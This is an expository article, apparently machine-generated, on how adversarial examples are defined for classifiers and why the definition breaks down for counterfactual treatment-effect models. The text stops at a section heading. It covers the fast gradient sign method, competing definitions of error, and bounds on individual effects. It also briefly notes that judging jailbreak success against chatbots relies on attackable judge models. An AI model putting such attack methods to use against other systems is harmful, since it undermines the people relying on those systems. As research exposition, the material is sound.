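# Defining Adversarial Examples and Error in Causal and Counterfactual Models

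## What are an adversarial example and a counterfactual model?

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but causes a machine-learning model to make an error. In the usual example, someone changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see, and a network that recognised the object in the original identifies it as something else. Much of the early research concerned image classification, where a person can usually tell the right answer by looking at the picture.

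A counterfactual model predicts what would happen to a person under each of two courses of action, such as taking a drug and not taking it. The difference between the two predictions is the predicted effect of the drug on that person. A doctor might use such a model to choose a medication, or a government to decide who should get a place on a job-training scheme. Small changes to a patient's record can shift these predictions too, so it is natural to ask what an adversarial example would be here. The trouble is that nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same person, and part of the right answer is therefore missing. (The word "counterfactual" also names a kind of explanation of a model's decision, for instance the smallest change to a loan application that would have turned a refusal into an approval.)

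### Classifiers and the standard definition

A classifier is a function $h$ that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or blood-test results, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Developers fit it to examples with a true label $y$, the correct class for that input. They adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, to reduce a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the model's output is far from the label. The classifier is right on $x$ when $h(x) = y$.

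Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They took an image $x$ and a class $l$ other than the one the network assigned to it, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network return $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values within its legal range. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they replaced the requirement $h(x+r)=l$ with a penalty. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for class $l$, and searched for a weight at which the network returned $l$. They found a very close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, they altered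 a set of photographs so that the network labelled them all "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065.

A comparison on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, suggests that the networks were vulnerable to these specific changes rather than to any disturbance. They still classified 51% of the digits correctly when random noise made the images hardly readable, but adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The adversarial changes were also partly effective against networks with a different design or different training images.

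The more common formulation today drops the target class and asks only for a mistake. Given an input that the model classifies correctly, $h(x) = y$, the adversarial example is the nearest input that it misclassifies:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq y$$

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, which the researcher chooses. Two common choices are Euclidean distance and the max norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. Requiring the model to be right on $x$ excludes inputs that it gets wrong without any change.

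The condition that $y$ is still the correct answer for $x'$ is only implicit in this formula. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) states it explicitly, requiring that $x'$ lie within a distance $\delta$ of $x$, that a "ground-truth classifier" $g$ assign both inputs to the same class, and that the model agree with $g$ on $x$ but not on $x'$. The function $g$ represents how a human would classify the input. It has to cover inputs that no camera would produce, such as a photograph of a panda with noise added, which people still see as a panda. For images the condition seems harmless, and Szegedy and colleagues defended it by observing that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. Published definitions differ in how they treat this condition, and the differences matter more when the inputs are not pictures.

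Running a separate minimisation for each input is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead fixed the size of the change and asked which change of that size raises the loss most. Close to $x$ the loss is roughly linear, and its gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which it rises with each feature. If no feature may move by more than $\epsilon$, the best change under this approximation moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss: $x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it takes a single gradient calculation. It works because small changes to many features add up. In a linear model with $n$ features and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of features even though each still moves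 by only $\epsilon$. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (a change that leaves the digits easy for people to read), the method raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. A larger network of the same type as the deeper one, trained on such examples, had an error rate of 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the method's success as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested that explanation and found more non-linearity along the attack direction than along random ones, which counts against it.

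Both procedures use the true label $y$, the first in its constraint and the second in its loss. This causes no problem when the input is a photograph.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Suppose a patient either receives a drug ($T = 1$) or does not ($T = 0$), and the outcome is recovery (1) or no recovery (0). The potential outcomes framework, which goes back to work by Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974, assigns the patient two outcomes from the start: $Y_1$, the outcome with the drug, and $Y_0$, the outcome without it. The treatment then determines which of them anyone gets to see:

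$$Y = T \cdot Y_1 + (1 - T) \cdot Y_0$$

For a treated patient, the second term is zero and the observed outcome $Y$ is $Y_1$, so $Y_1$ is the factual outcome and $Y_0$ is the counterfactual one. For an untreated patient, the roles are reversed. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, described estimating causal effects as, in a sense, a missing-data problem. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each potential outcome, any study fills exactly half the cells.

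Trying both options on the same person at different times does not by itself reveal the missing outcome, because the framework treats the person at each time as a separate unit with one outcome missing. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of someone who did not take aspirin earlier and kept the headache, then took aspirin and lost it. The second headache might have gone away without the aspirin. Ruling that out requires assuming that the untreated outcome would have been the same both times, which the textbook calls a strong and fundamentally untestable assumption.

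Three quantities go by the name of "effect", and it is easy to slide between them. The individual effect is $Y_1 - Y_0$ for one person. The conditional average effect, or CATE, is the mean of that difference among people with the same recorded features:

$$\tau(x) = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X = x]$$

The average effect, or ATE, is the mean over the whole population, $E[Y_1 - Y_0]$.

The conditional average effect can differ from the individual effect of every patient it describes. Suppose a hundred patients have identical records, and 70 would recover only with the drug, 20 would recover either way and 10 would not recover at all. With the drug 90 recover and without it 20, so the conditional average effect is 0.7, but the individual effect is 1 for 70 of the patients and 0 for the other 30. Tran, Burghardt and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, also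 warn that the two effects differ, and restrict their survey to the conditional average on the grounds that the individual effect can never be determined from data. Papers do not always use separate names for the two. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, use "individual treatment effect" for $\tau(x)$, and mention in a footnote that others call it the conditional average.

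### What it takes to estimate an average

Comparing treated people with untreated people can give the wrong sign for a treatment's effect. The textbook's example is a set of 700 kidney-stone patients, half of whom had open surgery and half a less invasive puncture procedure. Surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and the puncture in 83%. But surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% to 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% to 69%). This happens because large stones are harder to treat with either method, and 77% of the patients with large stones had surgery, compared with 24% of those with small stones. Stone size is a confounder because it is related to both the treatment a patient gets and how the patient fares. Averaging the two within-group gaps, weighted by each group's share of the 700 patients, puts surgery about 5 percentage points ahead, rather than about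 5 points behind as in the overall comparison.

The figures of 77% and 24% are estimates of the propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given a person's features:

$$e(x) = P(T = 1 \mid X = x)$$

It is easy to find comparable patients when there is only one binary feature, but with thirty features hardly any two patients match exactly. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that among people with the same propensity score, the recorded features have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. Matching or grouping people on the score alone therefore removes the bias due to the recorded features.

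Whether that leaves an unbiased estimate depends on assumptions about how the data arose:

- **Consistency.** The observed outcome of a treated person is $Y_1$, and that of an untreated person is $Y_0$. This requires a treatment that means one definite thing. "Smoking" may fail the test if different types of cigarette do different harm.
- **No hidden confounding.** Among people with the same recorded features, who gets treated is unrelated to the pair $(Y_1, Y_0)$.
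- **Overlap.** For every $x$ the propensity score lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that both treated and untreated people of each kind exist.

The framework also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is doubtful for a flu vaccine.

The way these assumptions fit together takes only a line of algebra:

$$E[Y_1 \mid X = x] = E[Y_1 \mid X = x, T = 1] = E[Y \mid X = x, T = 1]$$

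The left-hand side covers everyone with features $x$, including people whose $Y_1$ is unobserved. The first equality holds because, without hidden confounding, the treated are representative of that whole group. The second follows from consistency. Overlap ensures that the treated group is not empty; otherwise, as *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) puts it, the comparison would be ill-posed. The right-hand side involves only observed data. The same steps with $T = 0$ give $E[Y_0 \mid X = x]$, and subtracting this from $E[Y_1 \mid X = x]$ gives the conditional average effect, but no similar derivation gives the individual effect.

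Of the three listed assumptions, the second usually causes the most worry. Shalit and colleagues note that data cannot confirm it, since a hidden confounder is by definition absent from the records, so the case for it has to rest on knowledge of the subject. In a randomised trial, the assumption holds by design. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, the treatment cannot depend on how sick a patient is, or on anything else about the patient that affects recovery. *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) states that randomisation therefore balances all features between the two groups in expectation, including those that nobody measured. Randomisation also gives every participant a known chance of either treatment, which ensures overlap, but it does not guarantee consistency.

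A simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* creates 500 patients for whom a treatment changes the outcome by about −0.5 on average. A "perfect doctor", who knows each patient's individual effect, treats only those whom the treatment will not harm. The treated patients then score 2.17 higher than the untreated, so the treatment looks excellent. In this simulation, the patients who benefit would also have scored well without treatment, which inflates the gap. A second doctor, who decides whom to treat by flipping a coin, gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true average effect.

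### A network with two outputs

The algebra above reduces the problem to two prediction tasks, one for the outcome with treatment and one for the outcome without it. The simplest approach is to fit a single model with the treatment as an input feature, then run it twice for each patient, once with $T = 1$ and once with $T = 0$. Another is to fit two separate models, one to the treated patients and one to the untreated. Shalit and colleagues proposed a design between the two, the Treatment-Agnostic Representation Network (TARNet). Its first layers, shared by all patients, turn the features $x$ into an internal representation $\Phi(x)$. The network then splits into two branches, or heads, where $h_1$ predicts the outcome under treatment and $h_0$ predicts the outcome without it. The shared layers are trained on data from every patient, and the split guards against the treatment losing its influence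 among many other features, as it may in the single model.

Training uses observed outcomes only. With squared error, and leaving aside weights and terms that penalise complexity, the network minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\{ Y_i - \left[ T_i \, h_1(\Phi(x_i)) + (1 - T_i) \, h_0(\Phi(x_i)) \right] \right\}^2$$

The bracket has the same form as the equation for the observed outcome, with predictions in place of $Y_1$ and $Y_0$. For a treated patient, the term with $h_0$ drops out, so training on that patient's record adjusts the treated head and the common layers but not the untreated head. Training on an untreated patient's record adjusts the untreated head instead of the treated one. *Representation Learning for Semiparametric Causal Mediation Analysis under No Essential Heterogeneity* (2026) uses this design to estimate a treatment's effect on an intermediate variable, and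 trains it the same way.

Write $f(x, 1)$ and $f(x, 0)$ for the two outputs. The predicted effect is their difference:

$$\hat\tau(x) = f(x, 1) - f(x, 0)$$

Suppose such a network gives a patient a 0.9 chance of recovery with the drug and a 0.2 chance without it. The predicted effect is 0.7, and a doctor who trusted the model would prescribe the drug. If both outputs are exactly right, people with this patient's record recover at the same rates as the hundred in the invented case above, so the drug would probably cure this patient but may make no difference. If the patient takes the drug and recovers, the recovery fits the first output, as far as a single case can, but the record will never contain an outcome to compare with the 0.2.

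## What is a model's answer compared with when it is called wrong?

To call a model's output wrong, we need a reference answer to compare it with. For an ordinary test photograph, the reference is the label that came with it. Once someone has altered the photograph, the reference could be the model's own answer on the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the altered version. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, observe that papers often leave this choice implicit. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the existing definitions by this choice and show that the same model can look robust under one definition and fragile under another.

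### Three definitions

Write $c(x)$ for the true label of an input $x$ and $h(x)$ for the model's answer. An attacker changes $x$ into a nearby input $x'$, which is a successful adversarial example under

- the prediction-change definition if $h(x') \neq h(x)$, so that the answer differs from the model's answer on the original;
- the corrupted-instance definition if $h(x') \neq c(x)$, so that the answer differs from the true label of the original;
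- the error-region definition if $h(x') \neq c(x')$, so that the answer differs from the true label of the altered input itself.

The term "corrupted instance" fits a setting where the model has to recover the label of a clean original from a damaged copy. The common formula $h(x') \neq y$, where $y$ is the label of the unaltered input, is a corrupted-instance definition, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses it. The error region is the set of inputs on which $h$ and $c$ disagree, and the attacker tries to push $x$ into it. Diochnos and colleagues list the original attack by Szegedy and colleagues under prediction change. That attack aimed for a chosen class different from the network's answer on the original image.

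Each definition gives two measures of a model. With $d$ for distance and $D$ for the distribution of inputs, the error-region versions are

$$\text{Risk}_r(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\exists\, x' : d(x,x') \le r \text{ and } h(x') \neq c(x')\right]$$

$$\text{Rob}(h,c) = E_{x \sim D}\left[\inf\{\, d(x,x') : h(x') \neq c(x') \,\}\right]$$

The risk is the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into errors with changes of size at most $r$. The robustness is the average distance from an input to the nearest error. Replacing $c(x')$ with $c(x)$ or $h(x)$ gives the other versions. At $r = 0$, the error-region and corrupted-instance risks both equal the model's ordinary error rate, but the prediction-change risk is zero, however inaccurate the model is.

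The three definitions coincide if the model is right on the original, so $h(x) = c(x)$, and the perturbation does not change the true label, so $c(x') = c(x)$. All three then compare $h(x')$ with the same answer. Diochnos and colleagues call the assumption about the true label "truth proximity". If it holds but the model may be wrong on $x$, the corrupted instance and error region definitions still agree, but prediction change can differ from them. If the model is right on $x$ but truth proximity fails, prediction change and corrupted instance agree, but neither determines whether the model has misclassified $x'$.

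Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, still use this taxonomy. They consider the three definitions nearly equivalent in practice, because accurate classifiers are usually right on the original image and small perturbations almost never change its true label. Petersen and Zech's definition includes both assumptions and also excludes altered inputs that a person would consider nonsensical. This removes the ambiguity, but the definition does not cover inputs where the assumptions fail.

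### An example with eight inputs

Suppose an input is a string of three bits, and all eight strings are equally likely. Distance is the number of bits flipped. The true label is the first bit, $c(x) = x_1$. The model returns 1 only if all three bits are 1, $h(x) = x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3$, so it relies on the right bit and on two irrelevant ones. The last three columns of the table give the smallest number of flips that produces an adversarial input.

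| Input | Truth | Model | Error region | Corrupted instance | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | | | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.625 |

Flipping the first bit of 000 gives 100, where the truth is 1 but the model still returns 0, so one flip reaches the error region. Changing the model's answer takes three flips, because the model returns 1 only on 111. For the input 011, a single flip gives 111 and changes the model's answer from 0 to 1, which is correct for 111. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions still count this as a successful attack.

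In the row for 110, the model is already wrong, so the distance to an error is zero. Flipping the last bit gives 111, which counts as an adversarial example under prediction change even though the model gets it right. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises a similar question about the usual definition: if a model misclassifies the original and gets a neighbour right, should the original count as the adversarial point?

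An attacker allowed at most one flip can succeed on seven of the eight inputs under the error-region definition, five under corrupted instance and four under prediction change. By average distance, the model looks more than twice as robust under prediction change as under error region.

The gap was much wider in experiments by Diochnos and colleagues on strings of 100 random bits, where the truth was again 1 only if every bit in a chosen set was 1. One learning algorithm starts with a model that requires all 100 bits to be 1 and drops any bit that is 0 in a positive training example. When the truth depends on 20 bits, only about one string in a million is positive, so a training set of 7,232 strings almost never contains one, and the model keeps all 100 bits. Its error rate is below 0.01%, since both it and the truth nearly always return 0. An attacker has to turn on every bit that is off,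 about 50 on average, to change the model's answer. Turning on only the relevant bits, which takes about 10 flips, is enough to cause an error, because the true label becomes 1 while the model still returns 0.

The three measures nearly coincided for a second algorithm, which keeps its models small, when the truth depended on 20 or more bits. So the divergence depends on the model as well as the task. These tasks also differ importantly from image recognition. In the three-bit example, flipping the first bit always changes the true label, so truth proximity fails at every input.

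### A model that is never wrong

A model that matches the truth exactly, $h(x) = x_1$, has an empty error region, so no number of flips produces an error and its error-region robustness is infinite. Under the other two definitions, flipping the first bit succeeds on every input, so its average robustness is only 1. The flawed model scored higher on both, at 1.125 and 1.625, so someone choosing by either measure would pick the model that is wrong on three of the eight inputs.

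Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, discuss the same choice under different names, "exact in the ball" for error region and "constant in the ball" for corrupted instance. Their example is a parity function, whose value depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so even a perfect model has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 when the attacker may flip a single bit. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers an attacker who may change any input into any other. The model with the lowest corrupted-instance risk is then a constant function, which ignores its input, while the true function still minimises the error-region risk.

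Diochnos and colleagues regard infinite robustness as the expected result for a perfect model, since it has no error region to push an input into. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe this as a restriction, because the error-region definition and the theorems that rest on it make sense only for imperfect classifiers. One such theorem, by Diochnos and colleagues, requires a nonzero error rate. If a classifier has a 1% error rate on long strings of $n$ random bits, changing about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ of the bits is enough to raise its error-region risk to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that means changing about 117.

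Part of this disagreement is about purpose. If the concern is that an attacker might cause errors, a model that makes no errors should get a perfect score. But a machine that sorts letters should recover the digit the sender wrote, even when a smudge has made a 1 look like a 7 to any reader. The original digit's label is then the right reference answer, and a model that reads every smudged digit as it now looks will send some letters to the wrong town.

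### Who labels the altered input?

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a misclassification without further assumptions. They accept that the others may be useful approximations when the true label of $x'$ is unavailable, but they separate the definition of an error from the method of estimating it. Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer the error-region definition, because they think an attacker's power should come from making the model's answer differ from the truth.

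Wang and colleagues call the error-region definition "typically not measurable" because altered inputs usually have no labels, so they use the corrupted-instance definition instead. They reject prediction change as a measure of overall performance because a network that always returned the same wrong answer would score perfectly. Prediction change needs no true labels, however, so it is easy to apply to a predicted treatment effect.

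Even if labelling were free, the data might not determine which answers are correct. Gourdeau and colleagues describe data in which the first two bits of every input are equal, and two candidates for the true labelling rule: one returns the first bit and the other returns the second. The candidates agree on every input the data could contain, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A model that returns the first bit makes no errors on such data under either candidate. But an attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the candidates disagree, and whatever the model returns there is wrong under one of them. The model's error-region risk is therefore 1/2 or more for at least one of the candidates. Choosing between them requires information about inputs that never occur naturally.

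In theoretical work, an oracle can supply the correct answer. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), the learner can query an oracle to check whether its model agrees with the truth everywhere within a given distance of a training point, and it receives a counterexample if the model does not. The paper is less strict about the choice of definition than Diochnos and colleagues are. It argues that the choice should depend on the problem, and that the error-region definition may suit problems where many inputs lie near the boundary between classes.

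For images, a person is the nearest thing to an oracle, and people have checked truth proximity directly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. The classifier got 2,629 of the 10,000 altered images wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then labelled those 2,629 images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, 28% of the supposed errors, were judged invalid because they no longer fitted their original labels. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same label as the classifier. Leaving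 out the invalid images raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The panel was small and not very independent, since its three members came from the team that trained the classifier, and the exact share depends on the rule for validity. The classifier was also unusual because it was trained to resist attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on such networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so 28% is probably too high for an ordinary network. Still, the test used a standard perturbation limit, and truth proximity failed often enough to change the result by almost six percentage points.

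The corrupted-instance definition counts too many errors here, but it can also miss some. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an attack that changes a handwritten digit into a different one while the model's answer stays the same. In one version, which limits the number of changed pixels, at least 70% of the people who saw the altered image agreed on the same new label for 48 of 100 digits. A model that keeps its old answer on such an image makes no error under the prediction-change definition, or under the corrupted-instance definition if it was right on the original, but it is wrong about the new digit. A classifier trained to resist ordinary perturbations gave the new label on 38% of the successful images, compared with 54% for a baseline classifier. This training seems to have made the model worse at recognizing real changes.

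Having people label every attack image is slow and expensive. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) says that researchers usually avoid this by copying the label of a known image to everything within a small distance of it. On this account, the limit on the perturbation is meant to keep the copied label correct and has little to do with making the perturbation invisible, so researchers should make the limit as large as they can without changing the image's class.

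How large a change can be without altering the correct answer depends on the measure of distance. Goodfellow compared pairs of MNIST digits, leaving out 1s because many look like 7s, with a copy of a 4 that was covered in random noise but still recognizable as a 4. In Euclidean distance, the noisy copy is 4.8 from the original, while the closest pair of digits from different classes, a 4 and a 9, are only 2.83 apart. A Euclidean limit that admitted the noisy copy would therefore also admit changes from one digit to another. Measured by the largest change to any single pixel, the noisy copy is 0.3 from the original and the closest pair from different classes are 0.76 apart, so a limit between those values admits the noise and excludes changes to another digit. Goodfellow notes that other tasks need other measures. For malware detection, the relevant changes are those that preserve what a program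 does.

### Defining the attack by its aim

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write Szegedy and colleagues' paper, prefers to define it as an input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. This definition does not mention small changes. For example, he photographed an apple in a mesh bag to fool a vision model, and the model tagged the photograph only as "material". There is no original image $x$, so $c(x)$ and $h(x)$ have no meaning, and the model's answer can only be compared with the correct answer for the photograph itself.

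This definition covers inputs whether or not they fool the model. If every adversarial example had to fool the model, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%, and nobody could use it to compare models. *SoK* (2024) instead reserves the term for crafted inputs that do produce an incorrect answer. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, as long as a paper makes clear whether it is counting attempts or successes.

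A more substantial part of Goodfellow's proposal is that a "mistake" is a departure from an absolute standard of correct behaviour, which human judgement only approximates. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) argues that if an output were wrong because it differed from the human answer, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible by definition. The paper's experiments nevertheless relied on truth proximity to determine the right answer, assuming that small perturbations do not change an image's true class. Considering the attacker's intention therefore settles which inputs to study but not how to find the correct answer.

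### Letting the data justify a change

Another response is to expect the model's answer to change wherever the true label changes. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) counts an altered input as adversarial only if the original label is still its most probable label under the data distribution. This definition works only for altered inputs that have nonzero probability under that distribution, and the paper leaves the general case to future work.

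*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) develops the idea with a distribution of two equally likely inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. If the two are closer together than the attacker's budget, the classifier that labels both correctly has a corrupted-instance risk of 1. A constant classifier, which is wrong half the time, has a risk of 1/2, the lowest possible. The fixed budget makes a justified change of label look like a weakness.

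Their remedy is to let the required stability vary from place to place. The standard of comparison is the Bayes classifier, which returns the most probable label for each input and so has the lowest achievable error rate. Where there is no data, they extend it by taking the label of the nearest region that has some. Let $B^h(x)$ be the largest ball around $x$ on which $h$ always gives the same answer, and $B^*(x)$ the same for the Bayes classifier. The model fails at a labelled point $(x, y)$ if

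$$h(x) \neq y \quad \text{or} \quad B^*(x) \not\subseteq B^h(x)$$

The model is allowed to change its answer near $x$ only where the Bayes classifier has already changed its own. The Bayes classifier always meets the second condition, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

Nobody knows the Bayes classifier in practice, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate the balls from data. For each labelled point, they find the distance to the nearest point with a different label and require the model to give the same answer everywhere within some fraction of that distance. If the fraction is at most one half, balls with different labels cannot overlap. One of their examples has four points, (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) with label 0, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) with label 1. A fraction of one half gives a radius of 0.1 on the left, where the classes nearly touch, and 0.55 on the right. A horizontal boundary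 at height 1 satisfies a uniform radius of 0.1 but fails the adaptive requirement at (1, 0.9), because it is only 0.1 from that point and the required radius there is 0.55.

Chowdhury and Urner proved that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point still approaches zero error as the data grow when they expand its training set in this way. The published version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), presents this as evidence for the title's claim. The proof has a serious restriction, because it assumes that every input has one fixed label. If two people with identical records can have different outcomes, the nearest point with a different label may be at distance zero, and the ball then has a radius of zero.

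### Recent definitions, and outputs that are not classes

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires truth proximity instead of assuming it. A perturbation is adversarial only if the altered input stays within the domain where the model has to work and keeps its true label, but the model gives it a different label. Under this definition, a perfect model has no adversarial perturbations, and a model that is wrong on the original input has one of size zero. With two classes, an altered input in the domain qualifies exactly when it meets both the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions, a combination that Diochnos and colleagues had called "strong" adversarial risk. The definition excludes digits that an attacker has turned into other digits, even if the model still gives the original label. Checking that the true label is unchanged still requires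 someone who knows it.

Language models are a case where no true label exists even for the original input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that success was relatively easy to define for attacks on image classifiers, but that an attack on a chatbot succeeds if the output is "harmful", a term with no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that these models judge less well than humans and may be open to attack themselves, so the reference answer can be wrong too.

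A model that predicts a number raises a smaller difficulty. Almost any change to the input will move its output slightly, so "differs from" has to become a distance or a threshold. Diochnos and colleagues note that their three definitions extend to any loss function. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (2022) compares the output on an altered input $z$ with the original label $y$, as in the corrupted-instance definition. It also mentions a formulation that uses the best function $h^*$ among those the learner could have chosen, with the loss

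$$\sup_{z} |h(z) - h^*(z)|$$

where $z$ ranges over the permitted perturbations of $x$. This is close to an error-region definition, with $h^*$ in place of the truth. It does not require anyone to label $z$, but it does require knowing $h^*$, which is the function the learner is trying to find.

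## Why does the standard definition fail when one outcome is never observed?

To apply the standard definition to a model that predicts treatment effects, we would replace the model's answer with the predicted effect and the true label with the true effect. But we can't observe the true effect on a patient, and an altered record may not describe any patient. It is also unclear whether "the true effect" should mean the effect on one person or the average effect among people with the same record. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

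### Half a label for the original patient

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the problem of the missing outcome its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. He wrote that "it is impossible to observe the effect of t on u", where t is the treatment and u is the unit (a person, a household, a plot of land). He emphasized "observe" because he thought other evidence could still bear on the missing outcome.

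The factual outcome narrows down the possible effects. If a treated patient recovers, the drug's effect on that patient was 1 or 0, and if the patient does not recover, it was 0 or −1. A prediction of −1 for someone who took the drug and recovered is therefore wrong, but no observation could confirm a prediction of 1. The standard definition requires the model to be right about the original input, which we can sometimes refute but never verify for an individual effect.

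A counterfactual outcome differs from an ordinary missing label because no one can collect it later. *Adversarial Distribution Balancing for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Schrod, Sinz and Altenbuchinger, 2023) compares effect estimation to domain adaptation, where developers train a model on labelled data from one setting and adapt it to another setting that has no labels. It treats the factual outcomes as the labelled setting and the counterfactual outcomes as the unlabelled one. The comparison fails in testing. Someone who adapts an image classifier to a new camera can pay people to label some of the new photographs and count the errors, but no one can observe the counterfactual outcomes needed to check an effect estimate in the same way.

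Even the factual half of the label is missing at first, because we observe no outcome at all for a patient who has not yet had treatment, as the textbook section *Problem of causal inference* mentions. A doctor would consult the model for exactly this patient, and an altered record could change the decision.

### An example with a very large trial

Suppose a randomised trial enrols a huge number of patients with identical records, and 60% recover with the drug and 40% without it, so the conditional average effect is 0.2. The trial does not determine the share $a$ of patients who would recover either way. The 60% who would recover with the drug consist of this group and the patients who would recover only with it, so the drug helps a share $0.6 - a$. Likewise, it harms a share $0.4 - a$, the patients who would recover only without it. The remaining patients, also a share $a$, would not recover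 either way. No share can be negative, so $a$ lies between 0 and 0.4.

| With the drug | Without it | Share | $a = 0.4$ | $a = 0.24$ | $a = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Does not | $0.6 - a$ | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Does not | Recovers | $0.4 - a$ | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Recovers | Recovers | $a$ | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Does not | Does not | $a$ | 40% | 24% | 0% |

The drug may help between 20% and 60% of these patients and harm between 0% and 40%. All three numerical columns give recovery rates of 60% and 40%, so the trial would look the same in each case. Enrolling more patients would make those two rates more precise without narrowing the ranges.

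Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved in general that even infinite experimental data do not determine the share harmed, unless the outcome under one of the two treatments is certain for practically every kind of patient. In his example, each of two versions of a web page gets clicks from half the users. Changing the version might affect nobody, or it might turn half the users into clickers and the other half into non-clickers. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits the bounds for a trial without recorded features to Gadbury and colleagues (2004).

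Knowing a patient's factual outcome helps only in some cases. Among treated patients who recovered, the share who recovered because of the drug is $(0.6 - a)/0.6$, which lies between one third and 1. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies this quantity under its established name, the probability of necessity. Among treated patients who did not recover, the share who would have recovered without the drug is $(0.4 - a)/0.4$, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

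Consistency, overlap and the absence of hidden confounding are enough to identify the two recovery rates, and therefore the conditional average effect, but not the share harmed. That share is the average of $(1 - Y_1) \cdot Y_0$, which depends on both outcomes in the same person, so the two recovery rates do not determine it.

Narrowing the range requires a further assumption about how the two outcomes are related. If the drug harms nobody, then $a = 0.4$ and it helps exactly 20%. If the record contains every cause of recovery other than the drug, and the rest is pure chance, the two outcomes are independent in the model that Watson and Beckers use, which gives $a = 0.24$ and a share helped of 36%. Allowing for chance does not by itself narrow the range, because they proved that the bounds are the same whether or not hidden causes fully determine the outcomes. But if both recovery and non-recovery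 keep at least a 10% chance under either treatment, whatever a patient's hidden condition, their formula puts the share helped between 27% and 51%. The 60/40 trial is compatible with each of these assumptions, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

### No label for the altered record

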